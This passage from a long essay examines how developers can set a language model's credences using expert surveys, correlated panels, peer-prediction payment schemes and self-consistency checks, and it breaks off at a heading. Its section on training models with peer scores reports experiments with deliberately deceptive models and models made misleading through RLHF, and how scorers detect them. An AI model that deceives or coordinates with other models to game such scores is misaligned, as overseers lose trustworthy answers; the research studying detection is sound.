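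A developer can correct for this if she knows what people believed at the start. Suppose 60 of 100 specialists began as believers and 50 of them still believe, while 6 of the 40 who began as nonbelievers now believe. The raw share of believers is 56%. If only 20% had begun as believers and people had changed their minds at the same rates, the share would be 0.2 × 50/60 + 0.8 × 6/40, or 29%. The 27-point difference is due to the starting mix.

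Specialists also differ from other philosophers about time, but self-selection is less of a worry here. Among respondents who chose a listed view, 65% of metaphysicians favoured eternalism, compared with 46% of non-specialists. Few people go into metaphysics because they were brought up to believe in eternalism, so the metaphysicians' greater support for it is more likely to come from the arguments, or at least from their teachers' opinions of those arguments.

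### How many independent opinions does a panel contain?

Many experts can learn the same mistake from their teachers. De Cruz repeats an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most Harvard students rejected it. Agreement among a hundred Oxford graduates is therefore weaker evidence for the distinction than a hundred independent judgments would be.

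Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. A standard formula estimates that number. Suppose the experts' errors all have the same variance v, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The average of n such errors has variance v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n, while the average of m independent errors has variance v ÷ m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives:

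effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 experts whose errors correlate at 0.2, the effective number of independent experts is 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 100 ÷ 20.8, or about 5. Adding experts soon makes little difference, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation between their errors.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,785 experts |
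|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,785 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.8 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Correlation between experts' opinions also widens the margin of error. If 60% of 100 independent experts favour a view, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points. With an effective number of 4.8 independent experts, it is about 22 points, so a differently educated group could easily have favoured the other side.

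A panel of AI models is cheap, but the models often err on the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

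In the same study, human annotators had a higher effective number than the models, at 4.0 to 5.8 across three datasets compared with 2.2 to 2.5. This comparison may overstate how well the annotators did, because the answer key was their own majority view. A mistake that most of them shared would have been counted as correct.

The effective number measures how independent judges are, not how accurate they are. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made ten judges by giving each of five small models two different prompts. The ten had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56 and an effective number of only 1.4, yet their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven models had an effective number of 3.8 but was right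 slightly less often, at 91.5%. Hossain and colleagues therefore warn against using the effective number to predict a majority vote's accuracy. Specialists could likewise be more accurate than other philosophers and still share more of their mistakes with one another.

For a question about time, nobody can calculate r, because that requires knowing who is wrong. A developer could measure r on checkable questions in the same field and assume it carries over, or try several values and see whether her conclusion holds. She can also look for panellists who rely on different evidence. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009) presents a mathematical model of expert judgement in which the most important source of correlation between judges is correlation between the cues they use. For Sarajevo, one historian who works in the Vienna archives and another who works in the Russian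 ones may add more than ten who have read the same English books.

Agreement among experts cannot replace this work. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined how expert panels did on questions with known answers and concluded that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed.

### Disagreement between equals

How far should a model's credence follow the experts? Philosophers have debated a similar question about people. Suppose two friends often split restaurant bills in their heads and are equally good at it. This time, one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. David Christensen argues that each should become much less confident in her own figure and give the other figure about as much credence.

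Adam Elga's general rule is to estimate, before looking at a particular dispute, how likely it is that you would be the mistaken one if you and the other person disagreed. For equals the estimate is 50%, and it should stay 50% once they disagree. Otherwise, someone could disagree with an equal ten times, decide each time that she herself was probably right, and conclude that she was the better judge without ever checking an answer.

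Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores the evidence itself. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2. One person reads it correctly and reports 0.2, while the other reads it carelessly and reports 0.8. Splitting the difference moves both to 0.5, as if the two readings were equally good. Kelly thinks the right credence depends on the original evidence as well as the disagreement, so the careful reader can sometimes stay fairly close to 0.2. This is hard to apply because the careless reader may feel just as careful.

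A language model that has read all sides gets its opinion largely from the writings of the people who disagree, so, unlike the friends, it can't count itself as another independent thinker. On Elga's and Christensen's view, it should stay close to the experts' average credence unless it has some reason, apart from the dispute itself, to trust one camp more. That exception may apply often. Elga points out that opponents on abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither regards the other as an equal.

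On Kelly's view, a model could give eternalism a credence of 0.7 even though only 40% of philosophers favour it, if the arguments support 0.7. But the model might be that confident because its raters liked confident answers. The developer therefore needs separate evidence that the model judges arguments well, and readers need to see the argument that led it to disagree with the experts.

In the PhilPapers survey, 70% of those who answered the question thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Roger White, whose argument De Cruz discusses, objects that if the evidence allowed either belief, letting your upbringing decide would be like taking a pill that produces one of the two at random. If the 70% are right, a grader should accept a range of well-argued credences rather than require one exact number.

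### When the consensus is morally wrong

Europe's leading moralists widely accepted slavery in 1700, so a model trained to match their views would have learned to defend it and would have scored very well. Today's consensus may contain errors just as serious. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) argues that humanity's moral record suggests that giving AI human preferences could cause catastrophe as easily as prevent it.

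They connect this worry with evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth. To illustrate the form of these arguments, they suppose you believe that baobabs are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

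Some of these arguments are local, which means they target only certain values, such as favouring our own species. A local argument about the distant future could be that natural selection would favour parents who cared most about their own children, whether or not strangers 10,000 years from now matter just as much. A survey finding that people care less about those strangers would then be weak evidence that they should. Global arguments target all moral beliefs at once. A developer can't avoid these by telling the model to follow "the true moral theory", because choosing that instruction is itself a moral judgement.

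One reply is that when an argument would overturn most of what we believe, it may be more reasonable to doubt the argument. Some philosophers add that the same reasoning would discredit many beliefs outside ethics. Others say that moral facts depend on our attitudes, much as etiquette does, so there is no independent truth that evolution could have missed. Dale and Saad accept that debunking arguments are extremely controversial, but note that even an unsound one can affect how confident we should be in different moral views. They also distinguish deeply mistaken values from roughly right ones, which we might still follow with tolerable results.

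Defenders of consensus can also say that we recognise the errors of 1700 only by relying on our present moral views. If those views are better, moral opinion has improved, and today's experts are a better target than their predecessors. I think this justifies using current opinion as the target but not fixing it permanently, since the same history suggests later generations will find errors in our views. That history is also a reason to keep minority views in the data. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery. A report of the full spread of opinion would have kept their position, along with their reasons if the developer recorded them, whereas a majority label would have removed it.

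### Matching opinion and estimating the truth

"What do philosophers think about time?" and "Is the future real?" need different answers. The first question can be checked, and the survey shares are a good answer to it. If a model is trained to match those shares on the second question and must name one view, it can do so only by telling 40% of users that eternalism is true and 18% that presentism is. Each user would get a confident answer chosen more or less at random. The model can avoid this by answering with a credence, but the credence should be its estimate of the truth, with the survey as part of its evidence.

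The same distinction affects how to read calibration scores. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) tested three small models on 2,100 decisions about whether a student had shown understanding of a mathematical idea, using the majority view of three experts as the answer key. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an expected calibration error of 0.051 on the 1,887 cases where the experts were unanimous and 0.209 on the 213 where they split. The error also rose from 0.066 to 0.374 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 0.094 to 0.180 for GPT-5.4 nano.

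Part of that increase may reflect justified doubt. A model that always picked the majority's answer on split cases and stated 67% confidence, matching a two-to-one vote, would be right every time when scored against the majority label. Its calibration error would therefore be 0.33, which penalises it for being as unsure as the experts. Haiku's average confidence did fall where the experts disagreed, from 0.909 to 0.833, and Burleigh considers its uncertainty on these cases at least partly appropriate.

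Doubt among the experts probably doesn't explain all of Haiku's error. If the whole 0.209 came from overconfidence, the model agreed with the majority on about 62% of split cases, with a stated confidence of 83%. Wrong labels could still account for part of that gap. Suppose the majority is right on only two-thirds of split cases, and the model's mistakes are independent of the experts'. A model that is right 87% of the time would then match the majority 62% of the time (0.87 × 2/3 + 0.13 × 1/3), and a stated confidence of 83% would be slightly too low. We can't tell from the data which explanation is correct. Scoring against the share of experts who chose each answer would at least stop penalising a model for reporting their doubt, but three people are too few to measure that share well.

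### A procedure for using experts

1. Write the question precisely and offer "there is no fact of the matter" and "I don't know enough" as answers. Ask for credences as well as a preferred view, and vary the order of the questions.
2. Choose panellists for their knowledge and for the variety of their evidence. For the Sarajevo question, this means historians who have used different countries' archives. For the distant future, a panel of philosophers can assess arguments, but the developer must also decide whose values count.
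3. Correct for selection. Compare the people who answered with those who didn't, and reweight for known differences. Ask panellists what they believed before they entered the field. In the PhilPapers survey, reweighting by gender and specialism changed few results by more than three percentage points, but it couldn't correct for traits the organisers hadn't recorded.
4. Correct for correlation. Try values of r such as 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, and calculate the effective number for each. If a conclusion holds only when the experts are independent, don't train the model to be confident in it.
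5. Set a date for repeating the survey. In 2020, 82% of respondents to a question about consciousness rejected the idea that any current AI system was conscious, but they were judging the systems of 2020.
6. Report the spread separately from the model's own credence, and explain any large difference. For example: "In a 2020 survey, 40% of the philosophers who answered favoured eternalism, 18% presentism and 17% the growing-block view. My own credence in eternalism is 0.45, mainly because relativity gives no reason to single out one present. I give 0.3 to there being no fact of the matter."

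## Scoring answers against other people's or models' answers

A survey about 1914 gives historians little reason to think hard or answer honestly. If their answers could be checked, a developer could pay them by Brier score. Peer prediction methods reward an answer according to how it relates to other respondents' answers, so they need no answer key. Economists and computer scientists devised these methods for people, and researchers now also use them to train and test language models.

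### Paying people to match

The simplest method, output agreement, rewards two people if they give the same answer. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built it into a computer game in which two strangers saw the same picture and scored by typing the same label. The game paired players at random for each picture and banned some words to stop them from agreeing on a code. It gave AI researchers cheap labels for their images.

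Lehmann illustrates the flaw with a picture of an Iberian lynx. Suppose a player recognises the species but thinks her partner has an 80% chance of typing "lynx" and a 5% chance of typing "Iberian lynx". She does better by typing "lynx", so the game never collects what she knows. At best, output agreement collects what everybody already knows. A historian who had found a revealing telegram in a Vienna archive would have to ignore it when answering the Sarajevo question, because her partner would not have read it.

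Scoring each person against the average of many answers helps a little. If someone trusts the average more than her own guess and expects the others to be honest, it makes sense for her to report what she believes. But the average still doesn't reflect the telegram's contents if nobody answering has read it.

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed paying people for how well their answers predict someone else's answer, instead of for matching it. Under their scheme, a journal uses one reviewer's verdict on a paper to update the probability that a second reviewer will recommend it, then pays the first reviewer according to how well the new probability fits the second reviewer's verdict. To calculate that probability, the journal must know in advance how common good papers are and how reviewers form opinions.

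Honest reviewing is an equilibrium of this scheme, meaning no reviewer gains by being dishonest while the others are honest. Rejecting every paper is also an equilibrium, and it can pay at least as well. In 2014, Gao and colleagues tested a minimal version on online workers. Over many rounds, the workers soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. A group paid a fixed fee was more honest, but the test favoured the fixed fee because honesty required no effort.

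### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) doesn't require the organiser to know anything in advance. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Her score is:

score = log(actual share of her answer ÷ average predicted share of her answer) + sum over answers of actual share × log(her predicted share ÷ actual share)

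The logarithms are natural, and the average of the predictions is geometric, which means it is the exponential of the mean of their logarithms. The second part has a weight of 1 here, though Prelec allows any positive weight. The first part is positive if her answer is more common than people predicted. The second part penalises inaccurate predictions and is zero for a perfect one.

Suppose 100 historians say whether a general war by 1920 would have been more likely than not if Princip had missed. Forty say yes, and each predicts that 35% of the group will say yes. Sixty say no, and each predicts that 25% will say yes.

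| | Historians who say yes | Historians who say no |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 40% | 60% |
| Average predicted share | 28.6% | 70.8% |
| First part of the score | log(0.40 ÷ 0.286) = 0.34 | log(0.60 ÷ 0.708) = −0.17 |
| Second part | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Total | 0.33 | −0.22 |

The minority earns more because its answer is more common than people predicted. Nobody can exploit this by switching answers, because nobody knows beforehand what share of people will give each one. A historian who says "no" expects 75% to agree with her. She also knows that colleagues who say "yes" will predict fewer "no" answers than she does, so she expects "no" to be more common than the average prediction.

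This reasoning works because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's opinions. Whatever persuaded one historian that war was likely has probably persuaded some of her colleagues too, so she predicts more yes answers than someone whose evidence pointed the other way. Each side therefore expects its own view to be surprisingly common. The argument assumes a large crowd in which everyone started from the same prior, meaning the probabilities they held before seeing their own evidence.

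Even if the assumptions hold, the score rewards giving an honest opinion, and an honest opinion can still be wrong. Honest opinions may be enough for the question about people living 10,000 years from now, if its answer depends on what a group values, but they are only a starting point for the Sarajevo question.

In most experiments on the Bayesian Truth Serum, researchers have not explained the formula to participants but told them that honest answers would earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it is effective. In one experiment he reviews, people asked about a hypothetical donation said they would give away 77% of their earnings, while people who really had to pay gave 44%. A third group, also asked about a hypothetical donation but assured that honesty would earn the most, said 47%. But the assurance is true only if everyone else is honest and the formula's assumptions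 hold, and it would influence people who believed it even if nobody calculated a score. In another experiment from the same research project, participants received no assurance and saw only their scores. They claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on, which is some evidence that the formula itself works.

Schoenegger (2023) found that the assurance significantly changed people's answers to four out of seven philosophical questions, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect. Even if the assurance does change answers, that doesn't show which answers are better. Lehmann also describes a survey of energy experts about oil prices in Australia. The formula gave high scores for predicting a rise of 11–25% or of 51% or more, but a negative score for predicting 26–50%, even though no actual price could make the middle forecast the worst of the three.

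### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two questions, what people answer and how they expect others to answer, to choose an answer rather than to pay people. Its rule picks the answer whose actual share most exceeds its predicted share. For example, suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many wrongly say yes and expect almost everyone to agree, while those who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to get it wrong. If 65% say yes and the average prediction was 75%, then "no" is surprisingly popular, with 35% against a predicted 25%, and the rule picks it over the majority's answer.

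They tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions. Across 490 questions, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. Lehmann reviews later studies with weaker results. One found no significant advantage over majority voting, and three others found little advantage over simpler methods, though the participants in those three knew so little that no rule could have helped much.

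The rule relies on the minority knowing something that the majority doesn't. Suppose 3 people out of 100 say that the universe is five minutes old, and each predicts that 10% will agree, while the other 97 predict 1%. The average prediction is about 1.3%, but the actual share is 3%, so the rule picks the five-minute universe. The common-prior assumption excludes cases like this, in which a few people think differently, but we can't tell from the answers alone whether a minority is informed or eccentric. When the question is about a state capital, we can find out by looking up the correct answer.

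### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues introduced reciprocal scoring. The organiser recruits forecasters with good track records, divides them into two teams, and pays each forecaster according to how close she comes to the other team's median forecast. If she believes the other team is skilled and hard-working, her best guess at its median is her best guess at the truth.

In June 2021, the researchers tested the incentive with ten checkable questions on topics including oil prices, COVID-19 cases and the temperature in New York. After exclusions, there were 1,284 online participants, randomly assigned to three groups. One group could win $100 for the best Brier scores. The second could win $100 for coming closest to an expert panel's forecasts. The third entered a $100 lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. Seventeen "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier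 tournaments, also took part. For each question, everyone gave a best estimate and four other figures that marked out a range.

| Group | People | Median error, best estimate | Median error, all five figures | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy incentive | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
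| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Lower scores are better, and zero is the average of the group with no incentive. Medians are negative because a few very large errors raise the average. On best estimates, reciprocal scoring was practically as good as Brier scoring, and both were clearly better than no incentive. With all five figures, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03).

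That second difference may mean only that the reciprocal group was less sure, not that it was less accurate. The measure adds up the squared distance between each of the five figures and the outcome. A forecaster minimises her expected total by giving the same number five times, so the measure penalises a wide range even when it reflects her actual uncertainty. The typical range under reciprocal scoring was wider than under Brier scoring on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two.

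Lehmann raises a more serious problem. The participants in this experiment predicted the superforecasters' answers rather than one another's, and the organisers scored the superforecasters against real outcomes. An ordinary participant probably assumed that the superforecasters knew more than she did, and so had a strong reason to aim for the truth. Two equally skilled teams predicting each other might behave differently, and experienced forecasters might also be better at colluding.

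#### When everyone gives the same lazy answer

Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, because anyone who changes their answer while the others keep theirs loses the prize.

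Suppose Anna always does the serious work, and the others know that someone does. Bob and Charlie can win only by doing it too, so the lazy equilibria disappear. But this assumes that everyone who works hard will reach the same number. Lebow and Levy both worked hard on the origins of the First World War and still disagree. In the invented figures used earlier, historians who sided with Lebow would put the chance of war at 27%, and those who sided with Levy would put it at 66%. If the other team splits between these two figures, its median will be the larger camp's figure, so a participant would earn more by working out which camp is larger than by studying Germany.

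Unshared knowledge also remains a problem. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that discuss freely. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the telegram, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the chances are not independent if only readers of Serbian could understand it. Whoever finds it also has to persuade about half of her team before the median moves much.

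#### The COVID-19 tournament

In a second study, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters in the summer of 2020. They estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with no change in policy, and under each of eleven policies and two combinations of policies. They had to assume that each policy began immediately and everything else stayed the same, because governments tend to impose mandates when deaths are already high, which would otherwise distort the comparison.

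The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to have the largest effect, with over 40,000 fewer deaths in 2020. Some later studies supported parts of the ranking, such as the small effects of contact tracing and of banning only large gatherings. The forecasters rated the stay-at-home order as the best single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, although the orders they covered were often less strict.

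Nobody can check the estimated effects, but the forecasts that assumed no policy change could be roughly checked, and they were far too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the United States reported almost 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the country had passed 316,000 by the end of September. Forecasters can agree closely about which policies work best and still share a large error about the epidemic.

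In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes given answers that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Karger and colleagues propose using the method to resolve old disputes about how history would have gone if leaders had chosen differently. The method could produce a careful estimate of the chance of war after Sarajevo, but two teams agreeing on the estimate would not show that it was right.

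#### Long-run forecasts

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, plan to apply the method to disasters that could threaten humanity. Forecasters who answer a question that will take decades to resolve also predict the other team's median answer, and that prediction is scored within days. Karger and his colleagues call these scores a "silver standard" and would trust them only if they make forecasts less erratic or less biased, or help to predict things that people can measure.

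A related method, choice-matching, ties the distant question to a nearer one. In Lehmann's illustration, people estimate how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and how likely a company is to reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Each person's pay depends partly on the accuracy of the milestone forecasts made by people who gave the same answer for 2100. A sceptic trusts other sceptics' milestone forecasts, so she wants to be grouped with them, and she can be only if she answers honestly about 2100.

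The companion question has to track the main one closely. Researchers in Warsaw paired people's willingness to pay for solar panels with their willingness to fund reforestation, but only 54% of the people they surveyed thought the two rose together, and 25% thought one fell as the other rose. It is hard to think of anything measurable in the next few years that would track a historian's view of 1914.

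### Markets that settle themselves

In an ordinary prediction market, traders profit by moving the market's probability towards the eventual outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the last participant's forecast. People arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. If the final forecast is r, everyone except the last few participants receives:

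payment = r × log(her forecast ÷ previous forecast) + (1 − r) × log((1 − her forecast) ÷ (1 − previous forecast))

If the previous forecast was 0.5 and the final one is 0.7, reporting 0.6 scores 0.06 and reporting 0.7 scores 0.08. If everyone repeats the opening forecast, every score is zero, so forecasters aren't rewarded for all lazily repeating it.

The last few participants get a flat fee because they could otherwise profit by misleading the final forecaster. On the scale behind these payments, two people who agree on 0.7 each incur a penalty of 0.61, while two who agree on 0.95 each incur only 0.20. A participant whose report can sway the final forecast therefore gains by exaggerating her confidence. If the final forecaster couldn't see her report, she would gain by shading it towards the common prior instead. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that neither distortion is profitable if enough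 people with new information report after her, because their evidence outweighs her influence.

The proof requires that all participants share a prior, reason perfectly and know this about one another. Each person must also have at least a minimum of new evidence, and this evidence must be independent of everyone else's given the true answer. Historians who have read the same books do not meet the last condition. If there is no fact about how the altered history would have gone, the condition doesn't make sense, because there is no true answer to take as given.

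Lehmann reviews two trials of related markets. In the first, people used play money to estimate the share of black balls in an urn, and a self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one. But so few participants passed the comprehension check that many may have thought the self-resolving market was an ordinary one. In the second, with 78 participants, three kinds of self-resolving market did slightly worse than an ordinary one and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

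### Training language models on one another's answers

Language models can produce thousands of answers for peer prediction at little cost. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score them as follows:

1. Several models answer the same question.
2. A separate model, often a much smaller one, estimates how probable answer B is, given only the question. This model is the scorer.
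3. The scorer reads answer A and estimates the probability of B again.
4. Answer A earns log(probability of B after reading A) − log(probability of B before).
5. The procedure repeats this for every pair of answers and every scorer, and adds up the results.

A scores 0.92 if reading it raises the probability of B from 0.02 to 0.05, and −0.69 if reading it lowers the probability to 0.01. The probability of a whole essay is far smaller, but the same subtraction works. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps to predict a poorly informed one, but not the reverse, just as someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make.

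Qiu and colleagues rely on two theorems. The first assumes that all the models share a prior about how their answers relate. Honest answers and honest probabilities then form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher score on average. The second allows the priors to differ within a limit, as long as they come from the same population. With enough participants and scorers, honesty is then very probably close to an equilibrium, meaning that no model can gain more than a small amount by deviating. The theorem requires more models when the priors can differ more.

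In the main experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the one with the higher peer score. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the scorer had only 135 million parameters. Training on a model judge's verdicts worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

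The 37,079 questions came from tests in subjects such as mathematics, law and philosophy, and all had answer keys. Qiu and colleagues used the keys only to measure accuracy, not to score the answers. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work without the keys when questions have known answers for the models to converge on. It doesn't show that models will converge on anything useful when they discuss a question with no known answer, such as the one about Sarajevo.

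#### Why a weak scorer can beat a strong one

Model judges did worse than guessing at identifying deceptive answers from models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer scores still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues compare the scorer to a juror who hears from an informant. A weak juror relies on the informant more than a juror who could solve the case alone, so honest testimony helps more and lies do more damage, which makes honest and lying informants easier to tell apart.

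The pattern reverses with a strong scorer. The table shows how each kind of score correlated with whether an answer was correct, in a test on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of scorer or judge | Peer score | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
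| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a yes-or-no result tend to be low, but that can't explain why the peer score's correlation turns negative. Training on the peer score with a 7-billion-parameter scorer would have slightly favoured wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several scorers on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. For uncheckable questions, a developer would have to take that set from another subject and hope that the same scorer works for both.

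#### Judges that grade one another

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, apply peer prediction to judges instead of to answers. One model writes answers, and several others label each one correct or incorrect. For every pair of judges, the method counts how often they gave each combination of labels and calculates:

both "correct" × both "incorrect" − first "correct", second "incorrect" × first "incorrect", second "correct"

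The method splits a batch of questions into two halves and compares two judges' labels on each. For each half, it multiplies the number of answers both judges labelled correct by the number both labelled incorrect, then subtracts the number only the first judge labelled correct times the number only the second did. It multiplies the results for the two halves to get the reward. If the judges each label four of the eight answers in one half correct and agree on six of the eight, the result for that half is 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8. If one judge labels every answer correct, the result is zero, so approving everything earns no reward. The method uses the rewards to adjust how likely each judge is to give each label, without retraining the underlying models.

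With three small judges, the majority verdict reached 87.0% on hard school science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best rival method. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each, it rose only from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing.

The proof assumes that the judges' opinions are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that the models run separately. But the nine models in Kohli's study also answered separately and still tended to make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues limit their method to factual questions.

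### A shared mistake is predictable too

All these methods reward an answer for having something in common with other answers. What they share may be knowledge, a mistake that several models learned from the same books, or a habit of style. Under the algorithm of Qiu and colleagues, a feature that every answer contains adds little to the score, because the scorer already predicts it without seeing any answers. Shared mistakes and habits of style are a problem when they vary between answers and tend to occur together.

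In an invented example, two models independently weigh the evidence on Sarajevo, and each has a 60% chance of reaching the better-supported verdict. They agree 52% of the time, so reading one verdict raises the probability that the other matches it only from 0.5 to 0.52. The average reward for the verdicts is 0.52 × log(1.04) + 0.48 × log(0.96), or 0.0008. Each model also opens its essay with either the alliance system or the archduke's driver taking a wrong turn, and they choose the same opening 90% of the time. The average reward for the openings is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or 0.37, about 460 times as much. Training on this score would teach the models to coordinate their openings long before it improved their judgement.

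Qiu and colleagues' results fit this worry. The correlation between average peer score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher-scoring answers tended to be less accurate. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models may differ less in their priors about science and mathematics. Essays about 1914 are closer to the humanities than to mathematics.

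They also varied the number of deceptive models in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest models, but once there were two, the deceivers scored higher. A much smaller scorer still gave the honest models higher scores when there were two deceivers, and gave mixed results with three.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the method only measures resemblance to the majority. Weak scorers still detected deception well when the models came from different families and, in some tests, when honest and deceptive models were equal in number. The method also detected one of the misleading models that Wen and colleagues had produced with RLHF. So peer scores can detect more than similarity, at least when some models give the right answer and others withhold it. Honest errors that most models share are harder to detect, because no model is withholding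 the right answer.

A developer can reduce the influence of style by having another model rewrite each essay as a plain list of claims before scoring. This would remove the matching openings, but not a shared false belief about Germany's war plan. Using models from different companies helps only to the extent that they learned from different material.

### The common prior, and how good the evidence is

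Most of the proofs assume a common prior, so that people disagree only because they have seen different evidence. Lebow and Levy don't fit this assumption, because they have much the same documents but disagree about how governments behave. Lehmann notes that in published data, people often start from very different priors. The Bayesian Truth Serum would make the assumption easy to test, since people with the same prior and the same opinion should make the same prediction about others' answers, but he found no study that reported testing it.

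Lehmann concludes that nobody can yet recommend these methods for science, policy or business. The evidence is limited, and many participants didn't understand how their answers affected their pay. He adds that the methods should be compared with simply asking people, which mostly works well. He also warns that a complicated scheme can make matters worse by distracting people or encouraging collusion.

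In one of the better experiments he describes, the researchers explained the payments in full. Participants had to identify which of two boxes the researchers had chosen, and could do unpaid chores to get more evidence. They did the most chores when betting on the true box, fewer when betting on other people's answers, and fewest when paid a fixed fee. Those who did more chores were more accurate. Peer-based pay can therefore make people work harder than a fixed fee does, which matters if the alternative is an unpaid survey that historians complete in five minutes.

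Complex scoring formulas are less of an obstacle for language models than for people, because training can push a model towards high scores without the model understanding the formula. But training also searches for high scores much more persistently than people do. The workers in Gao and colleagues' study found the false reports that paid best just by playing repeatedly, and a training run can involve hundreds of thousands of answers. None of these methods can detect when every respondent swaps "yes" and "no", because the scores stay the same.

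Before using peer scores on an uncheckable question about Sarajevo in 1914, a developer should test them on history questions with known answers that most of her models get wrong. If the correct answers score lower than the popular mistake, peer scoring will probably reward popular mistakes about 1914 too.

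## Testing and rewarding a model's consistency with itself

A developer can also compare a model's answers with one another, which requires neither an answer key nor a second respondent. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.6 that a general war would have come by 1920 if Princip had missed. In another conversation, it gives a credence of 0.55 that Europe would have avoided such a war. Nobody can find out what would have happened, but the credences add up to 1.15, so at least one of them is too high.

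A bettor could profit from this whatever the truth. She sells the model one ticket that pays $1 if war would have come and another that pays $1 if it would not have come, at the model's own prices of $0.60 and $0.55. She collects $1.15, and only one of the tickets can win, so she pays out at most $1 and keeps at least $0.15. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on Bruno de Finetti's theorem, published in 1937, that credences in a finite set of events allow no Dutch book exactly when they fit some probability distribution. Such credences are called coherent.

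Credences that add up to less than 1 need more care. On David Lewis's account, both "would" claims can be false, in which case a bettor who bought both tickets would lose her money. A tester should therefore ask for the chances of war and of no war, and offer "no fact of the matter" as a third option in the question about time.

### Six checks on the Sarajevo question

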